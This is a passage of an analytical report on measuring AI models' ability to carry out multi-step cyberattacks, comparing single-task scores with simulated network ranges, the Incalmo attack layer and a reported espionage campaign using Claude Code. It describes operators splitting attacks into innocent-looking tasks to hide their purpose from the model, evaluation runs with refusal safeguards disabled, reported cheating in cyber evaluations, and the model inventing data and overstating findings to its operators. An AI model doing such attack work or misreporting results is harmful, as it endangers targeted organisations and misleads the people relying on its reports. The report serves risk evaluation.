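Small gains at each step can still produce a gain of this size. Suppose a scenario contains four steps as hard as the average vulnerability research task and two as hard as the average network attack task. Sol's chance of completing all six would be 0.85⁴ × 0.94² ≈ 0.46, while Astra's would be 1. If the two models joined steps equally well, Astra would succeed about 2.2 times as often as Sol. Multiplying Sol's 27% by this ratio gives 59%, the rate Irregular reports for Astra.

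The mix of four and two is an assumption, and other mixes would fit too. This mix also works fairly well for the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, where the predicted increase is about threefold and the actual increase is 2.9-fold in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 report, which revises GPT-5.4's average to 9%. But the same calculation predicts a relative gain of only about 10% from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4, and no relative gain could lift a model from zero to five scenarios. That earlier change is therefore better evidence of improved integration skills than the much larger gain from Sol to Astra.

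The atomic suite may also have missed much of Astra's improvement at single steps. A model can't score above 100%, so two of the three scores can't show how far Astra's ability exceeds the test. In Irregular's harder FrontierCyber suite, models must break into real software and hardware without planted flaws. Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges and Astra solved 86. If scenario steps are harder than atomic tasks, Astra may have improved at them by much more than the atomic scores suggest. But FrontierCyber doesn't isolate single steps, since an agent may have to investigate a system for hours and recover from several failed ideas.

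The evasion scores suggest that the steps in the scenarios differ from the atomic tasks. They stayed between 48% and 56% for every model in the table, while scenario success rose from zero to 59%. If every scenario included one evasion step as hard as the average atomic one, and the agent could neither retry nor avoid it, Astra could not exceed 52%. At least some scenarios must therefore have easier evasion steps or none, allow retries, or let the agent take another route.

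### A small private set and changing tests

Ten scenarios are too few for a precise estimate of Astra's gain. The average gain was 32 percentage points, but Irregular doesn't publish results for each scenario. If the gains had a standard deviation of 40 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain on similar scenarios would run from about 3 to 61 points, so an improvement would be likely.

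The tests also changed between reports. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Sol's three atomic scores are four to six points higher than in the Astra report, and there are 11 scenarios instead of ten. Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges in the first report and 34 of 226 in the second. Irregular tested Sol and Astra on the same version of FrontierCyber for the second report, so comparing their results within that report is more reliable than comparing them across reports.

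Another difference may be how long the agents could work. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success kept rising when UK AISI and Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual, especially for newer models. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Many earlier models had gained little from extra budget because they lost track of their state or failed to recover from mistakes. A scenario test with a tight budget can therefore miss the integration skills it is supposed to measure.

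Irregular allowed GPT-5.3-Codex 1,000 turns per atomic task and summarised its working text every 100,000 tokens. When the model gave up or asked for hints, Irregular told it to resume. An attacker could easily do the same, but then part of the persistence comes from the person or program that restarts the model.

Irregular keeps the tasks and scenarios private so that models can't learn the answers in training. As a result, outsiders can't check whether the scenarios contain harder steps than the atomic tasks or whether the grading is fair.

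Irregular also works closely with the developers whose models it tests. In *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, Irregular calls itself a trusted partner of OpenAI and Anthropic, which use its test suite. Irregular's *Publications* lists other joint work, including a paper with Anthropic on protecting AI models. When OpenAI's system cards repeat Irregular's results, they don't independently confirm them.

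These relationships could bias the results in either direction. A developer may want a new model to look powerful to customers and safe to regulators, while Irregular benefits if developers believe they need scenario tests. Irregular's reports aren't always favorable to the models. It concluded that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". Still, the exact scores don't deserve much confidence until another evaluator repeats the paired tests. UK AISI's tests of attacks on simulated networks provide a partial check on the scenario results.

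### Do task-only tests underestimate risk?

In Irregular's early results, GPT-5.2-Codex looked more dangerous on single tasks than in full scenarios. This doesn't fit Irregular's claim that task-only tests underestimate risk by hiding integration failures. Irregular concluded from the scenario results that the main risk was still help with separate tasks, not autonomous attacks.

The claim is more convincing about changes in risk. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 had almost the same atomic scores, so anyone following only those scores would have missed the first substantial success on scenarios. Two of the three atomic scores later reached their maximum and could no longer show further progress. Testing only single tasks can therefore lead people to overestimate what a model can do today and underestimate how quickly the danger is growing.

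How much a model helps also depends on the attacker's skill. CyScenarioBench focuses on people with little skill, who would rely on the model to organise the whole attack. If the model can't join the steps, it is less useful to them than its task scores suggest. A skilled team can join the steps itself, so a model with excellent task scores could help it a great deal without completing any scenario alone. For such a team, task scores are closer to the relevant measure, and a tester who looked only at scenario failures would underestimate the risk.

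A low success rate can also be falsely reassuring if failed attempts are cheap. Irregular therefore calculates the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's cost per success on CyScenarioBench was lower than GPT-5.4's by a factor of 2.7. The success rate rose by a similar factor, so most of the saving probably came from needing fewer attempts. Cost per success doesn't account for the risk that a failed attempt alerts the defenders in a real attack.

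### Identical steps, alone and in sequence

An evaluator would have to test the same steps alone and in sequence to find out how much of a scenario result comes from joining them. Irregular's published pairs lack this control because the atomic tasks are a separate set of challenges.

Three scenarios in OpenAI's range come close to providing it. In one, the agent has to find a permitted communication channel from a machine it has entered. In the second, it has to move to another machine and gain greater access rights there. The third combines the two. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex all passed the two simpler scenarios but failed the combined one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, which OpenAI considers a sign of better control and recovery over long tasks.

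However, the steps in these scenarios were not identical. In the combined scenario, the agent had to work through an intermediate machine with an unstable connection, which made communication itself harder.

OpenAI's standard for a pass also limits the comparison. A model that succeeded in 25% of attempts at each simple scenario would almost certainly pass both. If it joined them perfectly, it would complete the combination in about 6% of attempts, and would still fail all 16 attempts about 36% of the time. The three failures could therefore reflect unreliable steps as well as poor joining.

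A proper control would start with one path from an attack tree. The tester would save the state of the simulated network before each step, then run every model on each step alone, with that step's goal stated. Each model would then attempt the whole path from the start, given only the final goal. The scaffold, tools and total budget would be the same throughout. Dividing a model's success rate on the whole path by the product of its step scores would measure how well it joins the steps.

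The table illustrates this for a five-step path. The step scores are invented, and the actual rates are Irregular's scenario averages for Sol and Astra.

| Model | Each step alone | Product of the steps | Actual success | Actual divided by product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 85% | 44% | 27% | 0.61 |
| Astra, if its steps are good | 95% | 77% | 59% | 0.76 |
| Astra, if its steps are nearly perfect | 99.4% | 97% | 59% | 0.61 |

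The current results don't show whether Astra improved only at the individual steps or also at joining them. If it succeeded at each step 99.4% of the time, better performance on the steps would explain the entire gain. A 95% success rate would mean it had improved at both.

An additional set of runs could show what goes wrong between steps. The agent would continue from its own earlier work, but the tester would tell it the goal of each step as it came up. If its success rate was well below the product of the step scores, the likely cause would be a problem carried over from an earlier step, such as lost information or an unnoticed error. If the rate fell further when the agent had to choose each goal itself, the more likely problem would be sequencing or replanning.

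Unplanned routes complicate the comparison. In two of OpenAI's scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex found secrets in a logging service that the testers had exposed by accident, which let it skip part of the intended route. After OpenAI closed this gap, the model solved one scenario in the intended way but not the other. Closing such gaps keeps the steps identical but removes a chance to observe the model replanning. Testers could run both versions and record the route the model takes in each attempt.

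The cost should be manageable. According to UK AISI, Irregular's runs of 1,000 turns cost up to $20 for most hard tasks and close to $100 for a few. At $20 each, 100 attempts at each of five steps and 100 at the whole path would cost $12,000 per model. If the step scores were around 95%, this many attempts would be enough to estimate their product to within about eight percentage points. These prices are for models from late 2025, and the tester would also have to build the saved states. Irregular's attack trees are a useful starting point because they list the preconditions for each action.

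## Complete attacks on simulated networks

UK AISI has tested many of the same models as Irregular on cyber ranges it built itself. An agent starts with access to a simulated network and a final goal. Nobody tells it the steps or fixes anything along the way, so a completed run is an end-to-end success. In April 2026, the best model completed one of these ranges in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, two newer models had taken over a much better defended network in every run that technical problems did not cut short.

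### The Last Ones, phase by phase

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network that ends with the theft of sensitive data from a protected internal database. It has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and lists the kinds of work they involve. The table shows, in general terms, what each kind of work would have to pass on.

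| Phase | What later phases need from it |
|---|---|
| Exploring the network | A map of machines and services, including those already ruled out |
| Breaking into a machine | Working access, and a record of how to regain it |
| Obtaining logins | Each login, matched to the machines where it works |
| Moving to other machines | The route so far and the rights gained at each point |
| Analysing unfamiliar software | The facts about the program that a later step depends on |
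| Securing further access | A dependable way to reach the protected database |

A careless handoff can waste hours of the agent's work. Suppose the agent writes down a login but not where it found it. Much later, it tries the login on the wrong machine, gets rejected, and concludes that the login has expired. The error message is clear, but it leads the agent to suspect the login when the mistake is in its notes. The rejected invoices in the records project were misleading in the same way.

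Runs on this range can use up to 100 million tokens, and the scaffold summarizes the agent's working text along the way, so any of these details can also get lost.

### Single tasks and whole attacks in spring 2026

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It also succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level single tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and for a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development.

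| Model | Expert-level single tasks | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 73% | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | not given | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

GPT-5.5's score for single tasks comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which covers an earlier UK AISI report. In that report, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in only two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview scored 69% on the single tasks rather than 73%. Differences of this size between reports therefore mean little.

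Chance can also shift the results a lot when each model gets only ten attempts. If both Mythos checkpoints had a 45% chance of completing The Last Ones on each attempt, their totals would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had completed before, which makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

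UK AISI also counts the steps completed in each run, which gives some idea of how far the failed runs got. The first Mythos checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Three of its ten runs completed all 32, so the other seven averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, averaged 16 steps and never completed all 32.

If every step had carried the same risk of failure, a 30% completion rate would mean a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and the failed runs would have stopped after about 12 steps on average. They averaged about 18, which suggests the later steps were harder or the agent ran short of tokens. Seven failed runs are too few to be sure of this, and an average of 18 could come from some runs that stopped at step 10 and others at step 26.

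UK AISI's longest single tasks provide the best evidence that a whole attack requires something extra. Six of them would take a human expert between 8 and 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens, and solved the sixth every time once UK AISI removed the limit. Yet it completed the 20-hour attack only 3 times in 10, even with a much larger token limit than 2.5 million. If the failure rate per hour were constant, a 30% success rate over 20 hours would imply a success rate of 49% to 62% on tasks of 8 to 12 hours, far below what GPT-5.5 achieved.

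Joining the steps is one plausible source of the extra difficulty. The range may also include kinds of work that the six tasks leave out. Human times for such long tasks are rough because UK AISI has timed few people on them. As with Irregular's paired tests, the comparison would be much stronger if the single tasks were the range's own steps.

Open-weight models were somewhat behind. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, judged that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models on cyber capability. Their judgment covers cyber skills as a whole, so it doesn't show whether Kimi K3 was worse at the individual steps or at joining them.

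### An early obstacle in Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary IT systems, so UK AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness in attacking industrial equipment.

The problem affects any test in which the steps must be done in order. Let *a* be the chance of getting past the early obstacle and *b* the chance of completing everything after it. The agent completes the range with probability *ab*, which is zero whenever *a* is zero, whatever *b* is. An agent that can't open the old database in the records project would get the same score whether it was excellent or hopeless at cleaning data.

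For the same reason, the newer checkpoint's three completions don't show that it had become better with industrial equipment. Suppose the April checkpoint already had a *b* of 0.6 and the newer one had the same *b*. If the newer one got past the IT section half the time, it would complete 30% of its attempts. The completions show that the newer checkpoint had the later skills, but the older one may have had them too.

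Counting steps doesn't solve this, because it gives no information about the steps after the point where a run stopped. UK AISI could have started some runs of the April checkpoint after the IT section. Those runs would lack anything the agent would have learned on the way, but they would give a rough value for *b*. This matters because a human attacker may be able to get past the obstacle alone and then hand over to the agent. The agent's score of zero would greatly underestimate the help it could give that attacker.

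### A network without a planted route

The designers of The Last Ones planted its weaknesses themselves, so they knew the attack was possible and could list its steps. For its next major test, UK AISI built Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reported that the models had found unintended attack paths through the network.

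Zero Energy is a harder test of sequencing than The Last Ones, where an agent has to discover an order of steps that somebody has already worked out. On Zero Energy, the agent has to decide which lines of investigation to pursue without knowing whether any of them leads to the goal. The drawback is that evaluators have no list of steps against which to measure a failed run.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The agent began with network access but no login, and its only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research section.

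Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem ended one more. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI, which built the test, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. The institute knew the network and earlier models' results in detail, so its failed prediction is a reason to distrust forecasts of end-to-end ability based on earlier scores.

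GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this network, which puts its success rate above about 74%, with 95% confidence. If the attack had 20 stages (an invented number), each stage, including its handoff and any repairs, would have to succeed at least 98.5% of the time. An agent that often lost track of its work or failed to notice its mistakes could not have succeeded this consistently unless each attack needed only a few stages.

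The evidence is much weaker for other networks. Repeated runs on a single network show how reliable the model is on that network, but they are not 12 separate samples of its ability. In METR's data, an agent's attempts at the same task usually either all succeeded or all failed, and Zero Energy shows the same pattern for all three models. A second network with equally strong defences might have stopped both Astra models every time.

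### How the Astra models worked

Help Net Security quotes UK AISI's technical report on how the models attacked the better defended services. The models proposed hypotheses and ran experiments to check them. They combined findings from different systems, wrote their own tools and fixed ones that didn't work. This drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating system internals and cryptography. UK AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges.

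Each of these activities depends on at least one integration skill. An experiment with a negative result helps only if the agent accepts the result and changes its plan. To combine findings from two systems, the agent has to remember the first finding until the second makes it useful. To repair a tool, the agent has to recognise that the tool caused a failure it could easily have blamed on the target. Many of the vending machine agents failed at this kind of diagnosis.

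The passage is good evidence that the Astra models used these skills, but it doesn't measure how well they used them. For replanning, the most useful figures would be the number of plans a model abandoned and the time it spent on each, because a model could solve Zero Energy in every run and still waste hours on ideas its own experiments had already ruled out.

Some runs appear to have been much less efficient than others. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The model and the network were the same, so the typical run probably followed more dead ends or took a longer route.

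### Token budgets and memory

GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens across its 12 runs, so a limit of 73 million would have turned about half of the successes into failures. UK AISI's limit of 50 million tokens for its hardest single tasks would have lowered the score further, unless the model had used tokens more efficiently under a tighter limit.

A token budget that is generous for a single task can be too small for a whole attack, because the agent needs tokens to investigate, fail and try something else. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expects it would have got further with more.

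UK AISI keeps the limit at 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress on single tasks, so that it can compare new models with old ones. In February, it used this limit to estimate that models' time horizon, the length of cyber task they complete 80% of the time, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that UK AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. However, results obtained with the limit are a poor estimate of what an attacker with a few hundred dollars could achieve.

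A scaffold often sends the whole conversation to the model again at every turn, and token totals can include all of this repetition. GPT-6.2 Astra's total of 73.1 million tokens therefore does not by itself show that the model has an excellent memory, even though no context window holds that much text. If each turn added 1,000 tokens, the total after *n* turns would be about 1,000 × *n*²/2, which reaches 73.1 million after 382 turns. The conversation would then be only 382,000 tokens long and could fit into a context window of a million tokens without a reset.

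The same total could also come from a run with dozens of resets, in which the agent depended heavily on its notes. We can't tell from the 15.4 hours either, since an agent can spend much of that time waiting for programs to finish. The compaction in long runs on The Last Ones also doesn't show how the agent kept its state on Zero Energy.

To judge the model's memory, an evaluator would need to know how often the scaffold reset the context, what it preserved each time, and whether the agent then repeated failed experiments. These details matter because GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games depended heavily on which software preserved its reasoning. Until someone checks them, the Zero Energy results are evidence about the model and scaffold together, and don't show how much of the state the model kept by itself.

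### Conditions that made the attack easier

UK AISI had intended the models to break into the company's outer machines first, but a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal systems directly. Although they still had no login, UK AISI describes the starting point as "assumed compromise", meaning the attacker is already inside. We can therefore learn little from the results about the first phase of an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the router fault doesn't explain the difference between the models.

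In April, information was missing for Cooling Tower on what a model could do once inside the network. UK AISI will correct this by testing two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. The inside start will show what a model can do after entry, even if it fails to break in from outside.

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team and no AI system that responded to the attack. This matters for integration skills in particular, because an agent could test a wrong hypothesis, learn from the failure and try another with almost no consequences. In a company with a good security team, a few failed experiments might be enough to reveal the attack.

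Defenders would also change the network during the attack. They might close an account that the agent had noted as usable, so its notes would be out of date. They might also watch the agent for a day without blocking it, so every step would seem to succeed even though the attack had already failed. Zero Energy doesn't test whether a model would notice such a failure.

Other conditions helped the models. UK AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work and switched off a Windows security feature that didn't run well in the simulation. The network's software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. But the models had no internet connection, so they couldn't look anything up.

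It is harder to say which way the network's design biased the results. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. Cloud services would have required different methods, while users and old systems often give an attacker an easy way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. In the same article, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautions that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

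The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes UK AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could all improve the results. But the results are not a floor for success against real companies, because the success rate on a defended network could be lower than on Zero Energy.

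Haigh expects open-weight models with similar abilities during 2027, based on UK AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months. But UK AISI warned when it measured the gap earlier in 2026 that the result did not predict whether open models would reproduce the more recent jumps in ability. The date is therefore quite uncertain, though it would be unwise to plan on a much longer delay.

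### Which skill improved

GPT-5.6 Sol solved Zero Energy in none of its runs, while both Astra models solved it in all of theirs. An improvement in a single skill could produce this difference. If the attack contains one step that Sol can't perform and can't avoid, Sol will always fail, even if it plans, remembers and recovers from mistakes as well as the Astra models do.

The six-stage model shows how different improvements can lead to the same score. Consider an invented attack with 20 stages, where every handoff is sound 99.5% of the time. An agent whose steps work 80% of the time and that repairs none of its failures will complete about 1% of its attempts. That rises to about 80% if its steps improve until they work 99.4% of the time, or if its steps stay the same but it learns to notice and repair 97% of its failures.

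The first improvement is mainly technical skill, which good component tests would detect. Most component tests would miss the second, which would probably be more useful on pathways outside computer security. Irregular's results suggest that Astra improved at single steps, but they don't rule out that it also got better at repair.

The final score is even less informative about the two Astra models, because both reached 100%. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The cost fell by almost the same factor as the time, so if the two models cost about the same per token, GPT-6.2 Astra didn't just run faster but also used fewer tokens per success. It may have chosen better experiments, dropped failed plans sooner or repeated less of its earlier work.

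The agents' transcripts would help decide between these explanations. UK AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool for following an agent's work and checking an interpretation against the transcript. Evaluators could use it to compare how long each model stayed with a failed hypothesis and how often it rediscovered a fact it already had. They would also have to check how each run reached its goal, since UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations in July.

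An experiment could test whether Sol failed because it lacked a single step. The evaluators would find the point where Sol usually stops and give it the one discovery that the Astra models made there, without their notes or plans. If Sol then completed the attack in most runs, the missing discovery would explain most of its failures. If it still failed at various later points, its problem would be more general. In further runs, the evaluators could give Sol both the discovery and Astra's notes up to that point. Any additional success would show how much Sol had lost by keeping poorer track of what it had learned.

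## When software or people around the model join the steps

An attacker could give a model outside help, much as an experimenter might give GPT-5.6 Sol another model's notes. Software can keep records for a model that loses track of its work, and a person can check the results if the model can't tell when a step has failed. One objection is therefore that a model's weak integration skills matter little, because an attacker can get those skills elsewhere. Two cases from 2025 bear on this objection. In a set of simulated attacks, software took over much of the work, and a real espionage campaign combined a model, software and human operators.

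### A layer between the model and the network

Incalmo is software that sits between a language model and a simulated network. Singer, Jain and colleagues built it after finding that models failed at attacks involving many machines, as described in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks* (2025). They first used ten networks of 25 to 50 machines. Without Incalmo, the best result was one file out of 25, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet obtained in a single attempt. Anthropic, which took part in the research, reports that models using Incalmo fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four others.

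A model using Incalmo chooses from five broad tasks, such as exploring part of the network or moving to another machine, and ordinary software carries them out, so the model doesn't write the commands itself. One service keeps an up-to-date record of discoveries made during the attack, and another uses it to list routes that may be open. The model can query both services, so it doesn't have to keep everything in its context window.

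With a similar layer for the records project, the agent could give commands such as "merge the duplicates" or "export the cleaned customers", and the software would do the work and the bookkeeping.

### The same model with and without the layer

A later version of the study tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 40 networks with two systems, Incalmo and ExpertPromptShell. ExpertPromptShell was the best of the existing systems the researchers tried, and in it the model plans the attack and writes the commands. Each system had five attempts of up to 75 minutes at each network. The goal was to steal files or take control of machines.

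| Result | With Incalmo | With ExpertPromptShell |
|---|---|---|
| At least one target in at least one attempt | 37 of 40 networks | 3 of 40 |
| At least one target in every attempt | 28 of 40 | none |
| At least half the targets, all attempts combined | 21 of 40 | none |
| Every target, all attempts combined | 9 of 40 | none |

The figure of 37 uses a lenient standard, since obtaining one target in one of five attempts is enough. The last two rows combine the attempts, so even on the nine networks in the last row, Incalmo may not have obtained every target in a single attempt. Incalmo therefore succeeded end to end on far fewer than 37 of the 40 networks. But it still did far better by every measure, so its advantage doesn't depend on how strict the standard is.

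Singer and colleagues read the logs from two networks to see why ExpertPromptShell failed. Depending on the model and network, 47% to 90% of its tasks were irrelevant to the attack, and it carried out 6% to 41% of the relevant ones incorrectly. Its context also filled with clutter, and in one run a single command added more than 30,000 characters of file paths. Incalmo therefore had to compensate for failures of sequencing, such as choosing irrelevant tasks, as well as failures within a step, such as writing a wrong command.

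### What the layer supplied

The researchers removed parts of Incalmo in turn to find out which ones mattered, testing ten models from 2024 and 2025 on ten networks. With the complete layer, each model obtained at least one target on six to nine networks. Without the five broad tasks, no model succeeded on any network.

The models in that test still had both services and 19 smaller ready-made actions, which mirrored the ones the software used to carry out the broad tasks. Since they had working code for each action, the remaining difficulty was probably choosing the actions, ordering them and filling in their details, which the broad tasks had done for them. This is good evidence that poor joining of small steps was a large part of the original problem.

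Removing the models' access to the two services had a smaller effect, lowering their totals by one to five networks. But the software that carried out the broad tasks still used the services, so this comparison understates how much the bookkeeping contributed.

In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet planned the attack, and the researchers replaced the ordinary software for one or all of five tasks with versions that also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system failed on all three networks when they replaced the software for all five tasks, but could succeed on all three when they replaced it for only one, depending on which task it was.

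The failure looks like small weaknesses adding up, but one weak task could also explain it. If each of the five model-run tasks worked 60% of the time, for example, all five would work only 8% of the time. The researchers saw promise in all but one of the tasks, the search for useful information on a machine. If the model couldn't do that, the attack would fail however well it did the rest. The researchers also limited each model-run task to ten interactions, which left little room to recover from mistakes.

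### What the model still had to do

The model still had to replan. In one run with Incalmo, Sonnet 4 gained control of a server that offered no further access, then tried another server that did. But in other runs, some models stopped after obtaining one target, although the route service could have shown them further possibilities. In one attempt, Claude 3.5 Haiku broke into the same 15 servers twice without consulting its complete record of past work, wasting 35 minutes.

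Even so, the layer made more difference than the size of the model. Small models with Incalmo obtained every target on five of the ten networks, while larger models with ExpertPromptShell didn't do so on any. The model still had to be capable enough, since the researchers saw meaningful results only with closed models, not with the open ones they tried.

The networks had no active defenders, and the attacks relied on known vulnerabilities. Anthropic also notes that the researchers built some of Incalmo's tools with these scenarios in mind. Incalmo therefore helped partly because its designers knew the test, and an attacker would have to add other tools for a real network.

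### Newer models without the layer

In a later comparison, Anthropic used a simulation of the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the data from all 48 databases with Incalmo, but with only standard tools it misdiagnosed its situation and gave up before finding the target machines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five attempts with only standard tools, but it still made no meaningful progress without Incalmo on five of the nine networks tested.

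Anthropic suggests that the older model could already reason about strategy but lacked technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems alone. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because Incalmo supplied technical skill and bookkeeping together.

It is also unclear how complete the newer model's successes were. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes an Anthropic post saying that Sonnet 4.5 could take all the simulated personal information, but the detailed comparison lists only "2+" database files for the model.

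A finding that models need a specialised layer can become outdated within a year or so, as UK AISI's results for Mythos Preview suggest. Testing current models with such a layer may give some warning of what later models will do without it.

### Who did what in the espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, and reports a handful of successful intrusions.

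The operators chose the targets and built a software framework around Claude. The framework gave Claude separate technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and the operators claimed to be testing defences. Dividing the pathway into steps therefore helped hide its purpose from Claude.

The table compares this arrangement with Incalmo.

| Work | Incalmo | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|
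| Setting the goal | Researchers | Human operators |
| Choosing the next task | Model, with suggestions from software | Framework and model, with human approval at some points |
| Carrying out the task | Ordinary software | Model, mostly using existing tools |
| Keeping state | Software | Framework, with files written by the model |
| Checking results | Software and model | Model and human operators |

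Anthropic's account is unclear about whether Claude or the framework around it joined the steps. It credits Claude with dividing the attacks into tasks and, in another passage, with keeping track of the work over several days. Elsewhere, it describes Claude as carrying out instructions while the framework kept track of each attack, moved it between phases and combined results from different sessions. Claude's files also contained a record of discoveries and progress, so the work could resume after an interruption or pass to another operator.

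An evaluator trying to reproduce the campaign would need to know which of these descriptions is right. The campaign is weak evidence that Claude could sequence an attack if the framework decided what came next, and much stronger evidence if Claude decided and the framework only stored the results.

### What the 80 to 90% measures

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Its shorter summary puts human involvement at perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign. People decided, for example, whether to move from exploring a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen logins, and which data to take. In one case, an operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving while Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours.

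These figures measure how much of the work the model did, but not how far it would have got alone. People supplied only a few decisions and checks, but without them the success rate might have dropped slightly or fallen to zero.

Building the framework also took a lot of human work. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the system. The percentage for tactical work appears to leave this work out.

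Anthropic based its estimate on the number, speed and pattern of requests. The day after publication, it corrected the peak rate from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". Even the lower rate is too fast for someone to have typed each request by hand, but it doesn't show whether the model or the framework chose each next step.

Anthropic could also see only the group's use of Claude, so it may have missed work that the operators did by hand or with other software. In that case, the model's true share of the work was lower. CyberScoop reports that the group mostly operated from 9am to 6pm and took weekends off. Klein cited these hours as evidence of who the attackers were, but they also suggest that Claude seldom continued for long when the operators were away.

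### False findings and human checks

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It reported obtaining logins that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. According to Anthropic, the operators had to check all claimed results carefully, which remains an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The operators therefore supplied part of *d*, the chance that someone notices a failed step. Their checks probably caught some errors more reliably than others. A false login fails as soon as someone tries it, but a summary that omits half of a database may look complete. In the planted-error experiments, a monitoring model also struggled with incomplete data because it had no independent information.

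Anthropic gives no figures for how often Claude made false claims, how many of them the operators caught or how much time the checks took. Without these figures, nobody can calculate how reliable Claude was before the operators corrected it.

### What outsiders could not verify

Several security experts questioned the evidence. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have targeted them. He suggests that Claude's false claims may explain why so few of the roughly 30 attempts succeeded. Strong defences or cautious operators could also explain this, and Anthropic doesn't report why the other attempts failed.

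Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, made the same complaint about indicators and objected that the techniques were already widely available. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it. Anthropic also describes the tools as mostly standard and says the custom work was mainly combining them, so Beaumont's second point doesn't weaken the case for studying integration.

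Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, noted that the public doesn't know which tasks AI really accelerated, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the results were. Without those facts, we can't tell how much the model, the framework and the operators each contributed.

TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else can. Incalmo is a partial answer, because Sonnet 4 achieved far more with that layer than with the best existing system. But that result doesn't confirm that GTG-1002's framework worked as well as Anthropic describes.

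Anthropic is the main source and also sells Claude, so it has an interest in how capable the model appears. But it also disclosed failures that make Claude look less capable and admitted that attackers had misused its product. The broad division of labour is plausible, but the percentages are rough estimates that outsiders can't check.

### How far outside help answers the objection

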